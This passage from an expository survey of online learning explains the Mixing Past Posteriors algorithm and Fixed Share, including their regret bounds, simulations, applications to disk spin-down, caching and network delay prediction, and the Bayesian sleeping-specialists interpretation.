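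Each stored "posterior" results from applying Bayes' rule to the weights at the start of that round, but those weights were already a mixture of earlier posteriors. Koolen and van Erven (2010), in *Freezing and Sleeping*, therefore stress that the stored weights are not Bayesian posteriors in the usual sense. Bousquet and Warmuth could justify the update by Bayes' rule only with an approximation, and an exact Bayesian explanation did not appear until 2012.

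Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012) generalize the update in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*. Their algorithm follows the loss update with any function of all the posteriors so far, and exponential weights, Fixed Share and MPP are special cases. Their analysis also covers bounded losses that are not mixable.

### Three ways to distribute the shared weight

Bousquet and Warmuth compare three schemes for distributing the fraction α. The start-vector scheme is Fixed Share. The uniform-past scheme divides α equally among all earlier posteriors. The decaying-past scheme gives more to recent ones, in inverse proportion to their distance from the latest posterior.

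In the table, S is (T − 1) H(k/(T − 1)), the part of Fixed Share's bound that comes from locating the switches. The bounds are for log loss with α = k/(T − 1). The coefficients produce the weights for round t + 1, and Z = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t makes the decaying coefficients sum to α.

| Scheme | Coefficient of the latest posterior | Coefficient of earlier posterior q | Weights stored | Regret bound |
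|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start vector (Fixed Share) | 1 − α | α if q = 0, otherwise 0 | n | (k + 1) ln n + S |
| Uniform past | 1 − α | α/t | 2n | m ln n + S + k ln(T − 1) |
| Decaying past | 1 − α | α/((t − q)Z) | nt | m ln n + S + k ln((T − 1)(m − 1)/k) + k ln ln(eT) |

After 100 rounds, the uniform scheme gives every earlier posterior 1% of the shared weight. The decaying scheme gives 19% to the posterior just before the latest one, 1.9% to the one ten rounds before the latest, and 0.19% to the starting weights.

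The uniform scheme needs little memory because it uses only the average of the earlier posteriors. To update this average, a learner multiplies it by the number of posteriors in it, adds the new posterior and divides by the new count. The learner therefore stores n current weights and n averages instead of every earlier posterior.

No such shortcut works exactly for the decaying scheme, because every coefficient changes in every round. Storing all the posteriors for a thousand experts over 10,000 rounds would take ten million numbers. Bousquet and Warmuth reduce this to the order of n log t by grouping old posteriors into blocks and keeping only the average of each block. A new posterior forms a block of length one. Whenever there are three blocks of the same length, the learner merges the two oldest of them into one of twice the length, so older rounds end up in longer blocks. After 10,000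 rounds there are at most 27 blocks.

Within a block, every posterior gets the smallest coefficient that any of them would have had. Since the distances within a block differ by less than a factor of two, so do the coefficients. The bound depends only on their logarithms, so the approximation adds at most ln 2, about 0.7 nats, per switch.

### Why each expert contributes ln n only once

The proof for MPP combines the round-by-round identity for exponential weights with one simple property of mixtures. Let u be the weights that put everything on the comparison sequence's current expert. The learner's loss in round t then exceeds that expert's loss by

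D(u, w(t)) − D(u, w′(t))

where each relative entropy is just minus the logarithm of the expert's weight. Under MPP these terms do not cancel directly from one round to the next, because w(t) is a mixture and not simply the previous posterior.

The property is that a mixture stays close to each of its ingredients. All the terms in the mixture are non-negative, so each weight wᵢ(t) is at least βₜ(q) wᵢ′(q), whichever earlier posterior q one looks at. Taking logarithms gives

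D(u, w(t)) ≤ D(u, w′(q)) + ln(1/βₜ(q))

This inequality holds for every earlier q, so the analyst can choose the most useful one in each round. Bousquet and Warmuth choose the posterior from the last round in which the comparison sequence used the same expert. If the sequence has not used that expert before, they choose the starting weights. The algorithm never has to make this choice because it is only part of the proof.

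For the sequence 3, 3, 7, 7, 7, 3, the choices are as follows.

| Round | Expert | Posterior chosen in the proof | Its coefficient in the uniform scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | starting weights | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | after round 1 | 1 − α |
| 3 | 7 | starting weights | α/2 |
| 4 | 7 | after round 3 | 1 − α |
| 5 | 7 | after round 4 | 1 − α |
| 6 | 3 | after round 2 | α/5 |

Write D(q) for the relative entropy between u and the posterior after round q. Apart from the logarithms of the coefficients, expert 3's three rounds add

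[D(0) − D(1)] + [D(1) − D(2)] + [D(2) − D(6)] = D(0) − D(6)

to the regret. The sum jumps straight from round 2 to round 6. Expert 3's weight may have fallen a long way while expert 7 was leading, but this has no effect on the result. D(0) is ln n, and D(6) is never negative, so expert 3 contributes at most ln n over its two segments together. Under Fixed Share, the proof would have to go back to the starting weights in round 6, and expert 3 would contribute ln n twice.

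The same cancellation works for every expert in the pool, however many segments it has. This gives Bousquet and Warmuth's main theorem:

regret ≤ m ln n + Σₜ ln(1/βₜ(qₜ))

where qₜ is the posterior chosen for round t. The extensions to mixable losses and to comparators that are mixtures of experts work as they do for Fixed Share.

The proof uses only the lower bound on each weight, so it also covers some updates that are not mixtures. For example, the learner could give each expert the largest of its terms βₜ(q) wᵢ′(q), instead of their sum, and then rescale the weights. The learner can also average two schemes when it is unclear which to use. If one scheme gets a fraction δ of the average, each of its coefficients is at least δ times its original value, which adds at most ln(1/δ) to each round's logarithm. If the schemes are averaged only within the shared part α, this extra term appears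 only at the switches.

### From the theorem to the bounds

The remaining term is the sum of the logarithms. In the T − 1 − k rounds where the comparison sequence keeps its expert, the coefficient is 1 − α. Under the uniform scheme, the coefficient at a switch is at least α/(T − 1). The k switches therefore add at most k ln(1/α) + k ln(T − 1), and setting α = k/(T − 1) gives the bound in the table.

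For the decaying scheme, the logarithm at a switch depends on how long the new expert has been idle, counted from its last use or from the start if it has not been used before. In any round, one member of the pool is in use and the other m − 1 are idle, so the idle times at all k switches add up to at most (m − 1)(T − 1). Because the logarithm is concave, the sum of their logarithms is largest when the idle times are all equal, so it is at most k ln((T − 1)(m − 1)/k). The factor Z is at most 1 + ln T = ln(eT), which adds at most k ln ln(eT).

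The difference between the schemes matters most when switches are frequent. If the comparison sequence switches in a tenth of all rounds and m is fixed, the counting target per switch stays about the same as T grows. The uniform scheme's bound per switch grows as ln T, so it eventually exceeds any constant multiple of the target. In the decaying scheme's bound per switch, only the double logarithm grows. Bousquet and Warmuth show that, if that term is ignored, the bound is at most about twice the target. When switches are rare, the uniform scheme can have the lower bound, as it does by a slight margin with 10,000 rounds, ten switches and a pool of three.

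Both schemes also make the learner go back through the whole past to find an expert that has never led. Bousquet and Warmuth avoid this in a refined version of the decaying scheme by reserving a constant part of the shared weight for the starting weights. The best size is (m − 1)/k, the proportion of switches that go to a new expert. They also make the coefficients fall slightly more slowly with distance, which replaces the double logarithm of T with one that depends only on k and m. They used this version in their simulations.

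### Paying twice for the switch times

The decaying scheme's bound exceeds the target mainly because it contains k ln(T/k) twice. The first copy comes from S and accounts for when each switch happens. The second comes from the waiting times and accounts for where in the past the learner can find the returning expert.

Most of the second copy is redundant. In the sequence 3, 3, 7, 7, 7, 3, the switch in round 6 goes back to the posterior after round 2, but the switch in round 3 has already fixed round 2 as the end of expert 3's first segment. With a list of the pool, one could describe the return by naming expert 3, which takes at most ln m nats. MPP stores past posteriors by round and has no such list, so the proof has to identify a returning expert by a round in which that expert was in use.

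As a result, MPP's guarantee is better than Fixed Share's only when there are enough experts. With 10,000 rounds and 100 switches among a pool of three experts, the decaying scheme adds at most 7.6 nats per switch on average for going back to an earlier posterior, and the uniform scheme adds 9.2. Fixed Share instead adds ln n, where n is the total number of experts. With a million experts that is 13.8 nats, so memory improves the bound. With a thousand it is 6.9, and Fixed Share has the better guarantee even though nearly every switch is a return.

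The actual loss can be much lower than these bounds, because the proof uses only one earlier posterior at each switch. In the example where A leads for 200 rounds and returns after another 200, the uniform scheme's bound counts only the posterior from the end of A's first segment, which has coefficient α/400 and so adds ln 400, or 6.0 nats, to ln(1/α). But all the posteriors from A's first segment favour A, and together they give it nearly half of the shared weight, so the actual addition is about 0.7 nats.

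Koolen and van Erven proved a stronger bound that takes such contributions into account. A comparison sequence splits the rounds into subsequences, one for each expert in the pool. The original theorem uses only the split that matches the comparison sequence, while theirs adds up the contributions of all possible splits. They expect this to make a large difference in practice, because many splits may contribute. However, they also construct an example where it does not help. It has T experts, each with infinite loss in every round but one, so only one split contributes and the original bound is exact.

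Bousquet and Warmuth ended their paper by asking whether a learner could avoid some of the extra loss from encoding the switch times twice. They also left open a formal proof that every online algorithm must incur a loss related to the length of the sequence's description.

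## What memory changed in simulations and early applications

Because actual losses can be far below the proven bounds, Bousquet and Warmuth also compared MPP with Fixed Share on artificial data, using 20,000 experts that included a small pool of good ones. Other researchers have since used both kinds of update on practical problems such as saving battery power and managing computer memory.

### Twenty thousand experts, one of them good

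In the simulations, the outcome of each round is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The good expert for the current segment predicts a uniformly random number within 0.15 of the outcome, and every other expert predicts one within 0.5 of it. Under square loss, the good expert loses 0.0075 per round on average and the others lose 0.083.

The learner merges the predictions using a rule of Vovk's, with c = 1/2 and a learning rate of 2. At that rate, the good expert's weight typically grows by about 16% per round relative to any other expert's, or by a factor of about 2,000 over 50 rounds. This growth explains most of what happened in the simulations.

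Bousquet and Warmuth set the learner's parameters to the values that were best in hindsight. They set the switching rate α to k/(T − 1). For MPP, they used the refined decaying-past scheme, which reserves part of the shared weight for the starting weights.

### Faster recovery, but only for returning experts

The basic run has 1,400 rounds in seven segments of 200, and the good experts are, in order, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2. Exponential weights finds expert 1 in the first segment and stays with it, so it does well only when expert 1 is the good one. Fixed Share recovers after every switch, and each recovery adds roughly the same amount to its loss. MPP recovers faster than Fixed Share at the four switches that return to an earlier expert, but not when expert 2 or 3 becomes the good one for the first time.

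MPP switches back to a returning expert faster than Fixed Share because it leaves that expert with more weight. Under Fixed Share, an expert that is not currently good settles at a weight of about 1.5 × 10^−6. When it becomes the best again, its weight grows by 16% per round, so it needs roughly 90 rounds to overtake the previous leader, which is almost half a segment. Expert 1 has led for 200 of the 400 rounds before its first return, so under MPP it keeps a weight of about 1% if the earlier posteriors all count equally, and it needs only about 30 rounds. Bousquet and Warmuth's plots show the same pattern, and each former leader's weight stays well above those of all the experts outside the pool.

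In a simulation where the best expert switches once, from expert 1 to expert 2, expert 1's weight falls exponentially fast after the switch under both Fixed Share and mixing past posteriors (MPP). Under MPP, this fast drop ends at a higher level, and the weight then declines much more slowly. The two algorithms still have the same total loss, because expert 1 never returns in this run and its extra weight is never useful.

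In a longer run, ten experts take turns of 200 rounds each for three full cycles, so each expert waits 1,800 rounds between turns. MPP does slightly worse than Fixed Share in the first cycle, when every expert is new, but clearly better in the second and third.

By a rough calculation, memory helps returning experts much more than it hurts new ones. With 29 switches and a pool of ten, the starting weights receive 9/29 of the shared weight, so a new expert gets at least 31% of what Fixed Share would give it. This adds at most about 0.6 to the square loss for each new expert. An expert that returns after leading for a tenth of all rounds gets about 1,400 times what Fixed Share would give it, which reduces the loss by about 3.6. With this many experts, memory therefore lowers the total loss even if only a small proportion of switches are returns.

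### An expert that is good only briefly

The most surprising result is that Fixed Share has a higher loss than exponential weights, which never switches, in a run where expert 1 is good for 200 rounds at a time and expert 2 for only 50.

Fifty rounds are too few for Fixed Share to switch to expert 2. Expert 2's weight grows about 2,000-fold in a short segment, but it starts at a few millionths and ends below 1%. When expert 1 becomes the good expert again, expert 2's weight falls back to where it was. Fixed Share therefore follows expert 1 throughout, as exponential weights does, but it also redistributes about 1% of its weight in every round. This can add nearly 0.005 per round to its loss, while expert 1 loses only 0.0075 per round when it is good. Exponential weights avoids this extra loss by treating the short segments as noise.

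MPP has the same difficulty in the first few short segments. However, each of these segments adds some posteriors in which expert 2 has a higher weight than before, and the mixing step uses them from then on. Expert 2 therefore starts the next short segment at a higher weight and rises further, which adds posteriors with still higher weights. After five short segments, it starts high enough to take over within the 50 rounds.

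This gradual rise can happen for several experts at once. In a run of 21,000 rounds, expert 1 predicts well for 140 rounds at a time, and eight other experts take turns in the 60-round gaps. About 1,600 rounds pass between turns for each of the eight, yet under MPP all their weights rise in parallel.

### Uniform and decaying memory perform alike

Bousquet and Warmuth report, without plots, that the uniform and decaying-past schemes performed essentially the same in all the simulations, despite having different bounds. The update that gives each expert the largest of its terms, instead of their sum, did about as well.

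The basic run suggests that the choice of scheme matters so little because either scheme gives a returning expert far more weight than Fixed Share would. When expert 1 returns after 400 rounds, the uniform scheme gives it about half of the weight that goes to earlier posteriors, and a scheme whose coefficients fall in inverse proportion to distance gives it about a tenth. Both shares are thousands of times larger than the 1/20,000 that Fixed Share would give. The difference between them changes the square loss by only about 0.8.

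The refined scheme also decays more slowly than that. Its coefficients are proportional to 1/d^γ, where d is the distance into the past, and the exponent that minimizes the bound is

γ = 1 − 1/ln((k − m + 1)/(m − 1))

The formula gives an exponent of 0.70 for the run with 30 switches between two experts and −0.44 for the basic run. An exponent of zero would weight the earlier posteriors equally. The negative value would favour the oldest ones and lies outside the range that the bound covers. Bousquet and Warmuth do not list the exponents they used in each run.

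### What the simulations leave open

The simulations are a favourable test for memory. Bousquet and Warmuth chose the sequence of good experts, so they knew that most switches would be returns. Only one expert is good at any time, a returning expert is as good as it was before, and the other 19,999 have no lasting differences in skill. In real data, many experts are likely to be similar, and a former leader may be weaker when it returns.

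The simulations also do not test MPP with the wrong values for the number of switches and the size of the pool, which determine how it divides its weight. Fixed Share also used its best switching rate, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but MPP has more parameters to set. Later researchers developed ways to set some of these values during the run, and experiments in 2026 used learned controllers.

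Bousquet and Warmuth also tried versions of both algorithms based on Variable Share, in which an expert gives up less weight when its loss is small. An expert that predicts well therefore keeps nearly all its weight, while a former leader that starts to fail gives up more. These versions did better than the fixed ones in the basic run, although Bousquet and Warmuth had not yet proved better bounds for them.

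### Spinning down a disk

Koolen and colleagues wrote in 2012 that MPP "significantly outperforms Fixed Share" in many practical applications, and cited one study on disks and one on caching. Neither study compares MPP with Fixed Share. Koolen and colleagues explain in a footnote that the disk experiments used precursors of MPP, and that MPP did better than those precursors in their own later tests on the same problem, but they do not show the results.

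In *Adaptive disk spin-down for mobile computers*, Helmbold, Long and colleagues (2000) studied how long a portable computer should wait before stopping an idle disk. Stopping the disk saves battery power, but restarting it takes energy. The experts are 25 fixed waiting times, and the learner uses their weighted average. Each round is one idle period, and an expert's loss is the energy it would have wasted compared with a perfect decision, divided by the energy needed to stop and restart the disk.

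Suppose stopping and restarting a disk takes as much energy as ten seconds of spinning. An expert that waits four seconds before stopping the disk wastes nothing on a three-second idle period, because the disk never stops. If the period lasts a minute, the expert uses 14 seconds' worth of spinning energy where stopping at once would have used ten, so its loss is 0.4. If the period lasts six seconds, the expert still uses 14 where leaving the disk spinning would have used six, so its loss is 0.8.

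The update is a form of Variable Share without memory. An expert with loss ℓ keeps a fraction (1 − α)^ℓ of its weight, and the learner divides the rest equally among all 25 experts. Helmbold and colleagues used 63 days of disk activity recorded on Hewlett-Packard computers in 1992. They chose the parameters on the first day of one disk's record and tested them on the other 62 days, which is more realistic than tuning in hindsight.

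They repeated the test for 20 different restart costs. On average, the learner used 94% as much energy as the best fixed waiting time chosen in hindsight, and 55% as much as a one-minute wait. Its energy use beyond the unavoidable minimum was 77% of that under the best fixed time. The exact parameters mattered little, and varying α between 0.05 and 0.1 changed the result by less than a quarter of a percent.

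The learner gained by following bursts of disk activity. Its waiting time could change tenfold within minutes, growing when the disk was busy and shrinking when it was idle. This is good evidence that the learner adapted quickly, but it does not test memory. Remembering former leaders would also have helped less here than in the simulations, because finding one expert among 25 from equal weights adds at most ln 25 = 3.2 nats, compared with 9.9 for 20,000 experts.

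### Choosing a caching policy

The second study, *Adaptive Caching by Refetching* by Gramacy, Warmuth and colleagues, does use MPP. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of files a computer is likely to need again. When it is full, a rule called a caching policy decides what to discard, such as the largest file or the one unused for longest. The study used twelve such policies as experts. The learner simulates all twelve by recording which files each would have kept, without storing the files, so it knows which policies would have missed each request.

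After each request, the learner reduces the weights of the policies that missed it and then applies the uniform-past update. Gramacy and colleagues chose this update because it is simple and efficient. The policy with the largest weight controls the real cache. Since the learner picks one policy instead of merging them all, the regret bounds do not apply.

Real request records resembled Freund's problem. Over 30,000 requests, the policy with the fewest recent misses kept changing, but it was nearly always one of the same four. When Gramacy and colleagues shuffled the requests, the miss rates changed considerably, so the order contains information that a learner can use.

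After a switch, the cache still holds the old policy's files. Gramacy and colleagues tried three ways to replace them: waiting until someone requests a missing file, fetching files in the background, and fetching all of them at once. The table shows the percentage of requests that missed the cache, without counting the extra fetches as misses. The background column is for one extra fetch after each hit and five after each miss.

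| Record | Best single policy | Learner, on request | Learner, in background | Learner, all at once | Best sequence of policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workstation, one week | 5.5 | 6.1 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| One user, one month | 7.5 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 3.9 |
| Server, one month | 39.9 | 45.0 | 34.9 | 32.2 | 31.2 |

With background fetching, the learner missed 12% to 15% fewer requests than the best single policy in hindsight. Without extra fetches, it did slightly worse than that policy on one record and about 10% and 13% worse on the other two. The benefit therefore depends on having idle time to fetch files. If every extra fetch counted as a miss, fetching everything at once would do only about as well as the best single policy.

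Gramacy and colleagues did not run Fixed Share on the same records, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from memory and how much from switching at all. With twelve experts, memory can again save only a little, at most ln 12, or about 2.5 nats, per switch. Rodriguez, Martinez and colleagues later built LeCaR, a caching system that learns to choose between two policies. LeCaR outperformed ARC, an existing caching policy, by a factor of more than 18 when the cache was small relative to the files in use, but with only two experts, a memory of former leaders can add almost nothing.

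### Intrusion detection and network delays

*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System via online machine learning* (Nguyen and Franke, 2012) applied the uniform-past scheme to detecting attacks on web servers. According to course notes on the paper, the experts were four standard classifiers, and the data were two collections of web requests. One had 50,000 requests, 20% of them attacks, and the other had 61,000, 41% of them attacks. Exponential weights alone did about as well as the best single classifier.

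Nguyen and Franke shuffled the requests before testing the version with memory, to imitate an attacker who keeps changing methods. Shuffling makes the best classifier vary from one request to the next, but it also breaks up any long stretches in which one classifier is best. MPP needs such stretches to build up an expert's weight in the stored posteriors, so the experiment is a poor test of whether it helps to remember experts that did best earlier.

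Nunes, Veenstra and colleagues (2014) later considered MPP for predicting network delays but decided against it. A computer sending data over the internet by the standard protocol TCP waits for an acknowledgement and resends the data if none arrives in time. To set this waiting time, it has to predict the round-trip time. In *A machine learning framework for TCP round-trip time estimation*, they used Fixed Share with 100 experts, each always predicting one fixed time. In most cases, they penalized predictions that were too short more heavily than those that were too long, because short predictions cause unnecessary retransmissions.

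In a simulated wireless network with stationary computers, Fixed Share's average error in predicting round-trip times was 0.63 clock ticks of half a second each, against 1.54 for TCP's usual method, a moving average of past round-trip times. In live tests on Linux, Fixed Share was over 40% more accurate than both the usual method and an established alternative called Eifel. It also adapted faster to sudden changes in delay.

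Nunes and colleagues left out mixing past posteriors because it needs more memory and computing time, but the uniform scheme would have required storing only 100 more numbers.

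## Sleeping specialists: the Bayesian account (1997–2012)

Fixed Share makes the same predictions as Bayes' rule applied to a prior over sequences of experts. When Bousquet and Warmuth published mixing past posteriors (MPP), they listed finding such a prior for it as an open problem. Koolen and colleagues found an exact Bayesian account in 2012, using an older idea about experts that sometimes abstain.

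### The approximate derivation of 2002

In an appendix, Bousquet and Warmuth imagined that one expert is in charge in each round and generates its outcome. To choose the expert for round t + 1, a random process draws an earlier round q with probability βₜ₊₁(q), which is MPP's mixing coefficient, and puts that round's expert in charge again. If it draws q = 0, it picks any of the n experts at random. Under this model, Bayes' rule gives expert i the following weight for round t + 1, where the sum runs over rounds 1 to t:

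βₜ₊₁(0)/n + Σ βₜ₊₁(q) × P(expert i was in charge in round q, given the outcomes up to round t)

MPP uses the same formula, except that for each earlier round q, it takes the probability given only the outcomes up to round q and ignores later evidence about that round.

Suppose two experts give outcome 1 probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The learner uses the uniform-past scheme with α = 0.2, and the first two outcomes are 1 and 0. After the 1, the first expert has a posterior weight of 0.8. The 0 is evidence that the second expert was in charge in round 2. Since the process usually keeps the same expert from round 1 to round 2, it is also evidence about round 1, so the exact calculation lowers the first expert's probability for that round from 0.8 to 0.58. MPP keeps using 0.8. For round 3, it gives the first expert a weight of 0.463, while the exact calculation gives 0.441.

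Hindsight can make a much larger difference. In the earlier example of 20 ones followed by 20 zeros, Fixed Share gives the second expert a weight of 3% after the first zero. Given all 40 outcomes, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 80% that the second expert was already in charge in that round.

To use hindsight, the learner would have to revise its beliefs about every past round after every outcome, and Bousquet and Warmuth did not know how to do this efficiently. Fixed Share avoids the problem because it mixes only the latest posterior, which already reflects all the data, and the starting weights, which do not depend on the data.

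### Experts that may abstain

In *Using and combining predictors that specialize* (1997), Freund, Schapire and colleagues studied experts that predict in only some rounds. They called such an expert a specialist, awake when it predicts and asleep when it does not. Avrim Blum had proposed the setting shortly before, but his analysis, unlike theirs, assumed that some specialists never make a mistake and that at least one of these is awake in every round.

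One of their motivations was sorting news articles into categories such as politics and sport. A program can treat each word as a specialist that predicts only when the word appears in the article. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 words, but most of the specialists are asleep for any one article, so the computation stays small. Koolen and colleagues add that a prediction may also be missing because a human forecaster is unreachable or too expensive, or because an algorithm runs out of time or memory. Tosh and Hsu used the specialist setting in 2022 to build predictors that perform well on many overlapping groups at once, as described in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026).

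Every specialist may sleep through some rounds, so comparing the learner with the best specialist over all T rounds makes little sense. The goal is instead for the learner to do nearly as well as each specialist over the rounds when that specialist is awake.

### Giving sleepers the learner's own prediction

Bayes' rule requires a prediction from every expert in every round, even those that are asleep. The solution is to assume that a sleeping specialist predicts whatever the learner predicts. Koolen and colleagues credit this idea to Chernov and Vovk's *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009), which states it slightly differently. There, each expert scores itself and the learner with its own loss function, which is always zero when the expert is asleep. In both versions, a specialist and the learner have equal loss in any round that the specialist sleeps through.

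The definition seems circular, because the learner's prediction is an average that includes the sleepers, and the sleepers copy the learner. But it has exactly one solution. Suppose specialists A, B and C have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A gives the outcome 1 probability 0.8, B gives it 0.4, and C is asleep. The learner's probability p must satisfy

p = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2p

so 0.8p = 0.52 and p = 0.65. This is the weighted average of A and B alone, so C has no influence on it.

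Bayes' rule then multiplies each weight by the specialist's probability for the actual outcome, divided by the learner's.

| Specialist | Weight before | Probability of a 1 | Weight if the outcome is 1 | Weight if the outcome is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.615 | 0.286 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.185 | 0.514 |
| C (asleep) | 0.2 | 0.65, copied from the learner | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The update redistributes the awake specialists' combined weight of 0.8 between them, and C keeps its 0.2 whatever happens. Freund and colleagues had already used this update in 1997, without the copied predictions. Chernov and Vovk point out that an awake specialist gains weight when its loss is lower than the learner's and loses weight when its loss is higher.

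This property makes specialists useful for remembering old experts. Under exponential weights, a former leader loses its weight because it keeps predicting while another expert predicts better. A specialist that sleeps through those rounds keeps its weight, however long it sleeps.

Mourtada and Maillard (2017) call the device the "abstention trick" in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*. They show that with losses such as square loss, a sleeper's weight can rise slightly but never fall, because the learner's merged prediction may have a lower loss than the weighted experts guarantee. They also apply the trick to experts who join partway through a run, treating each as a specialist that was asleep until then. Under log loss, the learner's loss from a newcomer's arrival onwards exceeds the newcomer's by at most the logarithm of the number of experts who have joined by the end.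 The learner does not need to know this number in advance.

### The regret bound for specialists

Once the sleepers have predictions, specialists are ordinary experts, and the ordinary Bayesian bound applies to them. If specialist i starts with weight pᵢ, the learner's total loss exceeds the specialist's by at most ln(1/pᵢ). In the rounds when the specialist is asleep, its loss equals the learner's, so those rounds cancel. What remains is

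learner's loss − loss of specialist i, over the rounds when i is awake ≤ ln(1/pᵢ)

Freund and colleagues proved the more general version for a mixture of specialists with comparison weights u. Its left side is the u-weighted average of these differences, each taken over the rounds when that specialist is awake, and its right side is D(u, p), the relative entropy between u and the starting weights p.

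The general version makes it possible to assemble a comparator from parts. Suppose m specialists divide the rounds between them, so that exactly one of them is awake in each round, and let u give each of them weight 1/m. The left side is then the learner's regret against the whole sequence they form, divided by m. Multiplying both sides by m gives

regret ≤ Σⱼ ln(1/(m pⱼ))

where the sum runs over the m specialists.

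Freund and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that predicts the next bit of a sequence from the last five bits. The comparator is a table that gives a prediction for each of the 32 possible strings of five bits. The learner could treat each of the 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, such tables as an expert. It could instead use 64 specialists, one for each combination of a string and a predicted bit, each awake only when the last five bits match its string. Each table consists of 32 of these specialists. With equal starting weights, the bound is 32 ln(64/32) = 22.2, which is also the natural logarithm of the number of tables. Splitting the tables into specialists therefore reduces the number of weights from 4.3 billion to 64 without weakening the guarantee.

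They applied the same approach to a comparison sequence that switches between experts. For every expert and every interval of rounds, they created a specialist that follows the expert during the interval and sleeps before and after it. The weights of all these specialists can be combined into n totals, one for each expert, so the algorithm is as fast as Fixed Share, and it does not require T or k as inputs. But its bound grows by about 2 ln T for each segment, roughly one ln T for the start of the interval and one for its end, whereas Fixed Share's bound includes about ln(T/k) for locating each switch.

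These interval specialists also have no memory, because each wakes only once. When an old expert returns, the comparison sequence uses another specialist for it, and the bound grows by another ln n for finding that expert among all n.

### Splitting a sequence into circadians

Koolen and colleagues allow a specialist to wake more than once. Each of their specialists pairs an expert with a circadian, a full pattern of waking and sleeping rounds. The specialist predicts as its expert does when awake and copies the learner's prediction when asleep.

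In their example, three specialists are enough to form a comparison sequence with eight segments, whose experts are 3, 9, 7, 3, 7, 9, 7 and 3.

| Specialist | Seg. 1 | Seg. 2 | Seg. 3 | Seg. 4 | Seg. 5 | Seg. 6 | Seg. 7 | Seg. 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 3 | awake | asleep | asleep | awake | asleep | asleep | asleep | awake |
| Expert 7 | asleep | asleep | awake | asleep | awake | asleep | awake | asleep |
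| Expert 9 | asleep | awake | asleep | asleep | asleep | awake | asleep | asleep |

The specialist for expert 3 keeps its weight while it sleeps through segments 2 and 3, so it can resume in segment 4 with the weight it had at the end of segment 1.

The prior treats the two parts of a specialist as independent. It gives each expert probability 1/n and each circadian c a probability P(c), which the designer chooses. For a comparison sequence with a pool of m experts, the bound above becomes

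regret ≤ m ln(n/m) + Σⱼ ln(1/P(cⱼ))

The regret bound includes the term for identifying each expert only once, however often that expert returns. The rest of the bound depends on how much probability the prior gives to the right circadians.

### The prior that reproduces MPP

MPP's mixing coefficients determine a prior over circadians that makes Bayes' rule predict exactly as MPP does. For a specialist that is awake only in rounds r < s < t, the circadian has probability

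βᵣ(0) × βₛ(r) × βₜ(s) × 1/(t(t + 1))

and further awake rounds add further factors of the same kind. The formula is easiest to understand backwards. The last factor chooses the final awake round, which is round 1 with probability 1/2, round 2 with probability 1/6, round 3 with probability 1/12, and so on. The coefficients for that round then choose the awake round before it, and the process continues back in time until it draws zero, which means that there was no earlier awake round.

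In the sequence 3, 3, 7, 7, 7, 3, the specialist for expert 3 is awake in rounds 1, 2 and 6. Under the uniform-past scheme, its coefficients in those rounds are 1, 1 − α and α/5. The specialist for expert 7 is awake in rounds 3 to 5, with coefficients α/2, 1 − α and 1 − α. The same six coefficients appear in Bousquet and Warmuth's proof, where the analyst picks a past posterior for each round.

The small example with outcomes 1 and 0 shows why the predictions agree. The specialists awake in round 3 can be grouped by when they were last awake.

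| Last awake | Share of the weight awake in round 3 | Proportion of the group following the first expert | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2 | 0.8 | 0.416 | 0.333 |
| Round 1 | 0.1 | 0.800 | 0.080 |
| Never before | 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.050 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.463 |

The total of 0.463 is MPP's weight for the first expert. In the group that was last awake in round 1, the proportion is still 0.8, because these specialists were asleep in round 2 and its outcome didn't affect their weights. The number that was an approximation in the 2002 derivation is exact here.

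The groups keep their shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 after the learner has seen the data. Koolen and colleagues prove this by showing, by induction over rounds, that the specialists awake in a given round have together assigned the outcomes up to and including that round the same probability as the learner did.

Suppose the claim holds for all rounds before t, and take the group that is awake in round t and was last awake in round q. Up to round q, the group as a whole matches the learner by assumption. Between rounds q and t, its members are asleep and copy the learner. Every group has therefore given the outcomes before round t the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves the groups' relative sizes at their prior values, the coefficients βₜ(q). In round t, the learner's forecast is by definition the average over the awake specialists, so the claim holds for round t too.

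Among the specialists awake in round t, those following expert i therefore have weight equal to the sum of βₜ(q) wᵢ′(q) over all earlier q, which is the MPP update.

The proof gives each quantity in MPP a meaning as a conditional probability, under the prior and the outcomes so far:

| Quantity in MPP | Meaning for a specialist that is awake in round t |
|---|---|
| wᵢ(t) | Probability that it follows expert i, given the outcomes before round t |
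| wᵢ′(t) | The same probability once the outcome of round t is known |
| βₜ(q) | Probability that it was last awake in round q |

The condition that the specialist is awake in round t is essential. Unlike in the 2002 model, the weights here do not give the probability that expert i is the best or in charge.

Simpler algorithms correspond to simpler circadians. In exponential weights, where the latest posterior always gets all the weight, every specialist is awake from round 1 until it falls asleep for good. Under Fixed Share, a specialist can wake later but is still awake for only one unbroken stretch, like the interval specialists of 1997. MPP also gives some probability to patterns in which a specialist wakes up again.

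### Why the calculation is no longer hard

Computing the exact mixture over all sequences that use a limited pool of experts is NP-hard. The learner would need to give weight only to sequences in which at most m experts together cover every round. Koolen and colleagues avoid this by mixing over every specialist the prior allows, each a pairing of an expert with a circadian, and letting the specialists' awake rounds overlap or leave gaps.

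Computing the exact mixture in the matching problem from Bousquet and Warmuth's hardness proof would show whether q experts are enough to cover all 3q rounds. Under MPP with the uniform-past scheme, every expert has some weight in every round, so the learner gives the outcomes a positive probability whenever at least one expert is right in each round. That condition is easy to check, but it does not show that q experts are enough, so computing the probability does not solve the matching problem.

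The comparison sequence still matters in the analysis. The regret bound holds for every set of specialists that fits together, so an analyst can choose the best such set in hindsight, and the learner never has to find it.

### Why each switch counts twice

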